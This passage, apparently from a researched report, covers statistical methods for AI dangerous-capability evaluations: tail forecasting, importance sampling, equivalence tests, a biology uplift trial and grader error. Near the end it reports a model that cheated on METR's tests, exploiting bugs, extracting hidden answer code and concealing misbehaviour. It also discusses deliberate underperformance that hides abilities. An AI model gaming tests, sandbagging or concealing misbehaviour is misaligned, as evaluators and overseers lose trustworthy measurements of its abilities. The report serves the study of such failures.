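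2. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one find the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = *a*ψ + *b*.
4. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/*n*, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same proportion. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing a harmful response, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast is then 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, for 100,000. None of the first 1,000 queries would normally produce a harmful response, but under this forecast a deployment with 100,000 queries would include at least one that does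 so about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the result for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000.

They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries instead of a line to the top ten:

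| Measure | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the worst query's probability | 1.7 powers of ten | 2.4 powers of ten |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The log-normal forecasts do worse because ordinary queries dominate the fit and provide little information about the extremes. The lower rate of underestimation is valuable for safety, since a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. But an average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. If 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The method doesn't provide intervals, so a developer can't tell whether a given forecast is within a factor of ten or far off.

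In the main tests, the team also usually calculated the probability of one specific harmful response, because estimating a tiny elicitation probability by sampling takes a huge number of responses. This misses the other ways a model can express the same information. In a smaller test with 10,000 queries, the team sampled responses and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 1.5), and three-quarters of the time the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%. This test excluded substances for which at least one of the first 100 queries already exceeded that level.

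The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries, which would not hold if attackers adapted their requests. The team also never forecast the worst query for a deployment more than 1,000 times the size of its test. The method needs at least ten cases whose risks differ and can each be measured, so it is of little use for a test like The Last Ones, where every attempt is on one network.

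### Making the rare output common

Importance sampling can supply those measurements more cheaply. The evaluator draws outputs from an altered system that produces the rare event more often, then gives each output a weight to undo the alteration:

estimated rate = average over outputs *x* of (*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) × (1 if *x* is a success, otherwise 0)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model produces *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the altered model does. Suppose the original gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times and an altered copy gives the same responses 20% of the time. Each harmful response is 2,000 times as likely from the copy, so it counts as 1/2,000 of a success. If 100 of the copy's 500 responses are harmful, the estimate is (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. The original model would probably have produced no harmful responses in 500 attempts.

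The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered system can produce every output that the original can, but it can still be wrong in most tests. Suppose half of the original model's harmful responses are of a second kind, which the altered copy produces no more often than the original does. That kind has a 2.5% chance of appearing in 500 responses. In the other 97.5% of tests, the estimate is about half the true rate. When that kind appears, it counts as a full success and makes the estimate about 20 times too high.

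*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested the approach on very small models, where the true rates could be measured. The test was to estimate how often random inputs would make a model choose a particular next word or word fragment. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, using about 4.3 billion samples for each kind of input. The estimation methods could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

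Two versions of importance sampling, which searched for inputs that favoured the chosen output, gave the best estimates. Activation extrapolation came second. It fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extends it to the rare case. Unlike importance sampling, it can work even when nobody can find an input that causes the rare output. Its weakness is that it has to assume the shape of the distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that the earlier activation extrapolation method treats two parts of the internal values as independent when it has only made them uncorrelated, which can bias the result.

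Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a single-word output is unrealistic, since a developer could block the word. Angell, Singhal and colleagues later studied whole responses in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They used altered copies of five models to estimate how often each original model would respond harmfully to a given request. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

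The reference rates came from ordinary sampling, with 10,000 responses per request. One harmful response in 10,000 has a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so the reference is very rough for the rarest behaviour. The comparison also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful responses. Some of the reported estimates are as low as five in a trillion, and the study does not confirm any figures that small.

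Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change the probability of a harmful response by several powers of ten. A low estimate for one request is therefore weak evidence about the risk when another user words it differently. They estimated the risk of 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% of them to accurately predict the worst cases among the rest. This avoids the shortcut in Jones and colleagues' main tests, but it is a much easier forecast, because the second group was only 2.3 times the size of the first and a random split probably put versions of the same request in both.

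Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated rarer events and checked their results more carefully. They trained an altered copy of the model for each event and tested the method on more than 300 events with reliable independent estimates, some as rare as one in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

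These models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Extending the method to long tasks will be hard because the weight of an output is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the altered copy's probabilities differ from the original's by 1% in the same direction at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is about 21,000. An attempt on The Last Ones can use 100 million tokens. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which an outside evaluator may not have, and a reliable way to judge which outputs succeed.

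### Can these methods rank two systems?

A biased method can still rank two systems correctly if the bias is the same for both. Suppose the milestone method captures only a share *f* of a system's success rate, because some successful runs don't follow the planned route. Systems A and B, with success rates *a* and *b*, then get estimates of *f*_A × *a* and *f*_B × *b*. If A is better, the method ranks them correctly only when *a*/*b* is larger than *f*_B/*f*_A.

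In Højmark and colleagues' results, this share ranged from 50% to 99% on nine tasks and was about 3% on the program-editing task. If two systems differed as much as those nine tasks did, the method could hide a twofold lead. The Collatz and freon tasks show how a ranking could reverse. GPT-4o solved the freon task 91% of the time and the Collatz task 76% of the time, but the milestone estimate was lower for freon (56%) than for Collatz (67%). Similarly, when two systems are compared, a new model that finds its own routes could rank below a more predictable one even if it succeeds more often.

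Random error also makes the two systems' estimates hard to compare. In the earlier example, with three 10% milestones and 100 attempts at each, the estimates would have to differ by a factor of about four to be significantly different at the 5% level. Comparing the systems one milestone at a time is safer than comparing the products of their pass rates. If both systems start from the same prepared state, Fisher's or Boschloo's test can show whether one passes a milestone more often, without assuming anything about the rest of the task.

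Expert best-of-*N* is unsuitable for ranking because a system that works in many small steps gets more factors of 1/2 than an equally capable one that works in a few large steps. The experts can't fix this by making better choices.

Jones and colleagues tested tail forecasting on a closely related decision, which was whether to spend a fixed budget for attacking a model on a cheap attack generator or on one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. The forecasts correctly identified the generator that would find the more effective attack in 63% of 223 settings. Always picking the more common winner would have been right 54% of the time, so the forecasts added little. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two generators' results differed by more than a factor of 100. The team notes that forecasts tend to be too high, and that this bias grows the further they extend. It could have favoured the cheap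 generator, whose forecasts covered many more queries.

Importance sampling seems the fairest way to rank two systems, because its estimates are correct on average for both. But each system needs its own altered copy, and one copy may miss more kinds of success than the other. The remaining error is also large. If the errors in Yang and colleagues' estimates were independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, two estimates would have to differ by a factor of about 50 to be clearly distinguishable.

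Even accurate estimates may not give a single ranking. Angell and colleagues compared how many harmful requests two models would answer at least once over repeated tries. A Llama model answered fewer than a Qwen model when each request was repeated a few times, but more after 1,000 repeats. As with pass@*k*, which model is safer depends on how many times an attacker can try.

An evaluator can check whether milestone estimates are biased differently for two systems by first trying them on easier tasks that both systems sometimes complete. If the estimates come to 90% of one system's observed success rate but 50% of the other's, the two systems' estimates on a harder task aren't comparable. Similar percentages make a ranking on the harder task more credible, although the systems may still differ in how they approach problems that neither has solved.

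## When is a small comparison good enough to act on?

A small test can be enough to decide whether to release a model if the results rule out every difference that would change the decision. The evaluator also needs to weigh how harmful each possible mistake would be and look for errors that more attempts wouldn't fix.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did not differ significantly on The Last Ones, but the 95% interval for the difference was −12 to 60 percentage points, so the two systems could be equal or very unequal.

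Treating a non-significant result as evidence of safety also rewards developers for running weak tests. With three attempts per system, the p-value from Fisher's exact test can't fall below 10%, so a developer that tests its old and new models three times each is certain to find "no significant increase" in dangerous capability. A larger test would be more likely to reveal an increase and delay the release.

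### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the systems differ by an important amount unless the data show otherwise:

1. Before the test, choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to affect the decision.
2. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the systems.
3. Declare the systems equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero.

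The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether A could be ahead by the margin or more, and the other tests whether B could be.

A non-inferiority test checks for a difference in only one direction. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment isn't worse than the old one by more than the margin. In a dangerous-capability test, the evaluator wants to show that the new model isn't more capable than the old one by more than the margin, so only the upper limit on the difference matters.

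Small tests can seldom show that two systems perform about equally well. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both had perfect records on Zero Energy, but the 90% Newcombe interval for the difference in their success rates runs from −18 to 20 percentage points, which is too wide to show that they are even within 15 points of each other. If two systems each succeed half the time, it takes about 310 attempts per system to have an 80% chance of showing that one is less than 10 points better than the other. It takes about 430 to have the same chance of showing that the difference is less than 10 points in either direction.

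### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that represent reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that doesn't cause disease. One group of 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 people had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

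The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three. The one-sided p-value for a benefit from the models was 0.76.

The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which their sample would have distinguished with 90% power. Success was much rarer than planned, and they later calculated that the trial had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (a rise from 6.6% to about 17%).

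### Which claims about uplift does the trial exclude?

Uplift is the increase in what people can do when they have an AI system. The trial's ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The Newcombe interval for the difference runs from −10 to 7 percentage points. Together they sort the possible claims about the core tasks:

| Claim about completing all three core tasks | Excluded at 95% confidence? |
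|---|---|
| Models made success five times as likely | Yes |
| Models made success three times as likely | Yes |
| Models added 15 points, as surveyed forecasters expected | Yes |
| Models doubled the chance of success | No |
| Models made no difference | No |
| Models halved the chance of success | No |

Whether the trial excludes the planned increase depends on whether the increase is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The planned increase from 18.8% to 40.4% is 21.6 points, which the trial excludes. It is also a ratio of 2.1, which the trial doesn't exclude, because doubling a starting rate of 6.6% adds fewer than seven points.

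The same problem affects the choice of margin. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect uplift, not to rule it out, so applying a margin now is only an illustration. The 90% interval for the difference has an upper limit of 5.4 points, so the result would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10 points and narrowly fail one with a margin of 5. But a 10-point rise is not negligible. Among 1,000 novices, it would mean 100 extra successes on top of about 66.

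After seeing how few people finished, the team fitted a multilevel model to all five tasks. It estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Uplift on a whole project could exceed the per-task upper limit, because gains at several steps can multiply. Three independent steps with a ratio of 1.42 each would give about 2.9 overall. For this trial's core sequence, the same multilevel model estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

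Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 69% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (p = 5.9%). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 62.5% (p = 2.5%), but this comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out, who may have differed between the groups. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, although the steps aren't independent, because reaching a late step requires passing the earlier ones.

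The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models don't triple novices' success on these tasks, but it can't show that they provide no uplift. Hong and colleagues also caution against using it as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, better tools or more skilled users could produce larger effects.

### Weighing a missed danger against a false alarm

Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cost *M* and holding back a safe one would cost *F*. If *q* is the probability after the test that the model is dangerous, releasing it has an expected cost of *q* × *M*, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *F*. Holding back is the cheaper choice when:

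*q* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should hold the model back when the probability of danger exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%.

Suppose a dangerous model succeeds in 30% of attempts at some task and a safe one in 5%. Before the test, there is a 20% chance that the new model is dangerous. The evaluator makes ten attempts and can choose among several rules. The last column assigns a loss of 1 to an unnecessary delay and 20 to a missed danger.

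| Rule | False alarms if safe | Misses if dangerous | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always release | 0% | 100% | 4.0 |
| Hold back after 3 or more successes | 1.2% | 38% | 1.54 |
| Hold back after 2 or more successes | 8.6% | 15% | 0.67 |
| Hold back after any success | 40% | 2.8% | 0.43 |
| Always hold back | 100% | 0% | 0.8 |

Holding a model back after any success gives the lowest expected loss. After one success, the probability that the model is dangerous is 8.8%, above the 4.8% threshold, and after none it is 1.2%. A conventional one-sided test at the 5% level would require three successes, because a safe model gets two or more 8.6% of the time. The expected loss under that rule is more than three times that of the best rule, and nearly twice that of holding back every model without testing it.

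The best rule depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. If it were only twice as bad, the developer should hold back after two successes. This ratio and the initial 20% are judgements that can't be determined by testing, so the developer should publish them and show whether other reasonable values would change the decision. The developer can often run more tests before deciding. After one success in ten attempts, the burden of running ten more may be far smaller than the harm from either mistake.

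### The case for 95% power, and against it

Vaccaro and colleagues propose stricter standards for uplift studies because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. They mainly recommend 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, lenient corrections for multiple tests, and equivalence tests whenever a result isn't significant. Their example of an effect of concern is a fivefold increase in performance.

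The proposal's review of earlier work found that six of nine published evaluations showed no significant uplift, but one of those six had eight people per condition and another had ten. The recommendation on equivalence tests is the strongest part of the proposal, since it would stop developers from presenting such results as evidence of safety.

The 95% power target is less convincing. The proposal keeps the usual 5% significance level, so a single test would miss a fivefold uplift 5% of the time, as often as it would falsely flag a harmless model. That is better than the usual 80% power, which allows four times as many misses as false alarms. But if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the study should allow more false alarms than misses, as in the example above.

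A study with high power to detect a fivefold effect can still miss smaller effects that are dangerous. From a starting rate of 6.6%, detecting a fivefold increase with 95% power takes about 57 people per group, so Hong and colleagues' trial was large enough. Detecting a doubling takes about 530 per group. Whether a study meets the proposed standard therefore depends mostly on the size of effect that someone decides to worry about.

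Ratios are also unreliable when success is rare. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat any success with AI as a "novel-capability flag" if nobody succeeds without it, because the ratio is then infinite. But suppose a trial has two groups of 76 people, and the true success rate is 1% in both. About a quarter of such trials would have at least one success with AI and none without it. A flag like this is a good reason to investigate, but not a sufficient basis for a release decision.

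Lenient corrections also produce more false alarms, which is a serious drawback when following one up takes another eight-week laboratory trial.

### What the EU code and developers require

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can also show compliance in other ways, and enforcement starts on August 2, 2026.

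The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (in the Future of Life Institute's online copy) requires evaluations of the most capable models to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It also requires that evaluators have adequate time, and suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases.

One provision resembles a non-inferiority test. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model if, among other conditions, the new model's benchmark scores are no higher than the reference model's "within a negligible margin of error". The developer must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty. This classification exempts the developer from independent external evaluation, but the provision gives no figure for either margin.

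A developer could misread the margin of error as the uncertainty of its own test. Six successes in ten would then count as no higher than three in ten, because the interval for the difference includes zero. A smaller test would also make the exemption easier to get. The words "negligible" and "safety margin" suggest a stricter reading, in which the upper limit of the interval must fall below a small margin chosen in advance.

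More detailed advice is available but not binding. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) compiles practices for benchmarks and uplift studies. NIST has drafted voluntary guidance on benchmark tests, and the *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* describes its statistical advice. The draft identifies two sources of uncertainty, the randomness of a model's answers and the choice of test items, and warns that the analysis may miss others, such as the format of the prompt.

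Developers' commitments tend to describe thresholds in words. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to track whether models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" and Anthropic's promise to identify whether models "significantly help" people deploy weapons. Neither phrase sets a numerical margin, so two evaluators could agree on a study's results and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

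Published results are often hard to check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined over 100,000 reported results, mostly from ordinary benchmarks. About 96.5% of model-benchmark-metric combinations lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, and 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Disagreements that large could easily exceed a margin chosen for an equivalence test.

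### Elicitation, deliberate failure and unrepresentative tasks

More attempts reduce random error but do not reduce bias in the test. Suppose system A could succeed 60% of the time with good prompts and tools, and system B 40%. If the evaluators bring out only half of A's ability but nine-tenths of B's, the measured rates will approach 30% and 36% as the number of attempts grows. With 10,000 attempts each, B's lead would be highly statistically significant even though A is the more capable system.

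The EU code requires developers to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this requirement with what eight developers report. For example, it notes flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in weapons-related tests.

Participants in the laboratory trial probably made poor use of the language models. They had only four hours of training with them, and 40% of those assigned to use them never uploaded an image. But those who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped.

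Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out, because a model that hides an ability can look the same as one that lacks it. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. METR found this partly reassuring, since it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a later model showed far less of this behaviour, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that finding out whether it had would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

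Test tasks can also differ from the real danger. The laboratory trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the steps as separate tasks. A larger trial with the same design would measure uplift on those tasks more precisely, but it still wouldn't measure uplift on a complete project.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking that harmless stand-in tasks predict performance on similar tasks. They suggest that the prediction should explain at least 25% of the variation in results, but their appendix sets a much weaker standard, a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. A stand-in that barely met either standard would be a poor basis for a claim about a real weapon.

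### How scoring changed GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

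The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Sol's ranking depended on how cheating was scored. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview when cheating counted as failure, but that its estimate was far higher than either model's when cheating counted as success.

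None of the three ways of scoring cheating attempts shows what Sol would have done without cheating. Counting them all as failures assumes that Sol could never have solved those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes assumes that it always could. Discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. It can also overstate a model's ability, because the tasks on which the model cheats may be the ones it finds hardest.

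Suppose a model makes 20 attempts, with eight honest successes, six honest failures and six cases of cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those attempts are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With 2,000 attempts in the same proportions, each figure would be more precise, but the three would be just as far apart. A report should show all three, and evaluators can reduce the gap by fixing the loopholes and repeating the affected tasks.

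METR considers none of its estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That was a reasonable way to decide, but most of the evidence came from outside the time-horizon test. Some of the evidence also came from OpenAI, which had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

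### When the grader makes mistakes

Grading errors can hide a difference between rare success rates. Suppose a grader correctly identifies 90% of real successes (its sensitivity, *s*) and wrongly accepts 2% of failures (its false-positive rate, *f*). If the true success rate is *p*, the recorded rate is:

recorded rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

| True success rate | Real successes recorded | Failures recorded as successes | Recorded rate |
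|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.45% | 1.99% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 1.98% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 6.4% |

When one system's true success rate is 1% and another's is 0.5%, the first appears to succeed only 1.2 times as often. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 21,000 attempts per system, compared with about 4,700 if the recorded rates matched the true ones. A true increase from 1% to 5% appears as a recorded ratio of 2.2, so a study designed to detect a recorded ratio of 5 would miss it.

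Solving the equation for *p* gives a correction:

corrected rate = (recorded rate − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

For a recorded rate of 2.88%, the correction gives 0.88%/88%, or 1%, which is the correct rate. But the correction is unstable with small samples. In 50 attempts, the corrected rate is −2.3% with no recorded successes, 0% with one and 2.3% with two. Even with 500 attempts and a true rate of 0.5%, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points and is negative 22% of the time. Rounding negative values up to zero removes these impossible rates but biases the average upwards.

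The grader's error rates are also estimates. A recorded rate of 2.88% means a true rate of 0.4% if *f* is 2.5% instead of 2%, and 1.6% if *f* is 1.5%. If experts check 100 known failures and find that the grader accepted two, the 95% Wilson interval for *f* runs from 0.6% to 7.0%, which is far too wide for this purpose. Narrowing it to half a percentage point either side would take about 3,000 checked failures.

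Grading errors that differ between systems can make equally capable systems appear different. If two systems both succeed 1% of the time, but the grader accepts 2% of one's failures and 3% of the other's, their recorded success rates are about 3% and 4%. Faulty answer keys can distort other measures too. The Princeton researchers who commented on NIST's draft found that grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, made some agents look overconfident when their answers were right. Removing the known errors improved almost all agents' predictability scores.

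When successes are rare, having experts check every recorded success is usually better than relying on the formula. In 1,000 attempts with a true success rate of 1%, the grader would record about 29 successes, of which 9 would be real. Checking those 29 removes the false positives and restores the twofold ratio between systems at 1% and 0.5%, provided the grader's sensitivity is the same for both. It doesn't recover the successes the grader missed, so the experts should also check a sample of recorded failures, starting with the attempts that came closest to succeeding.
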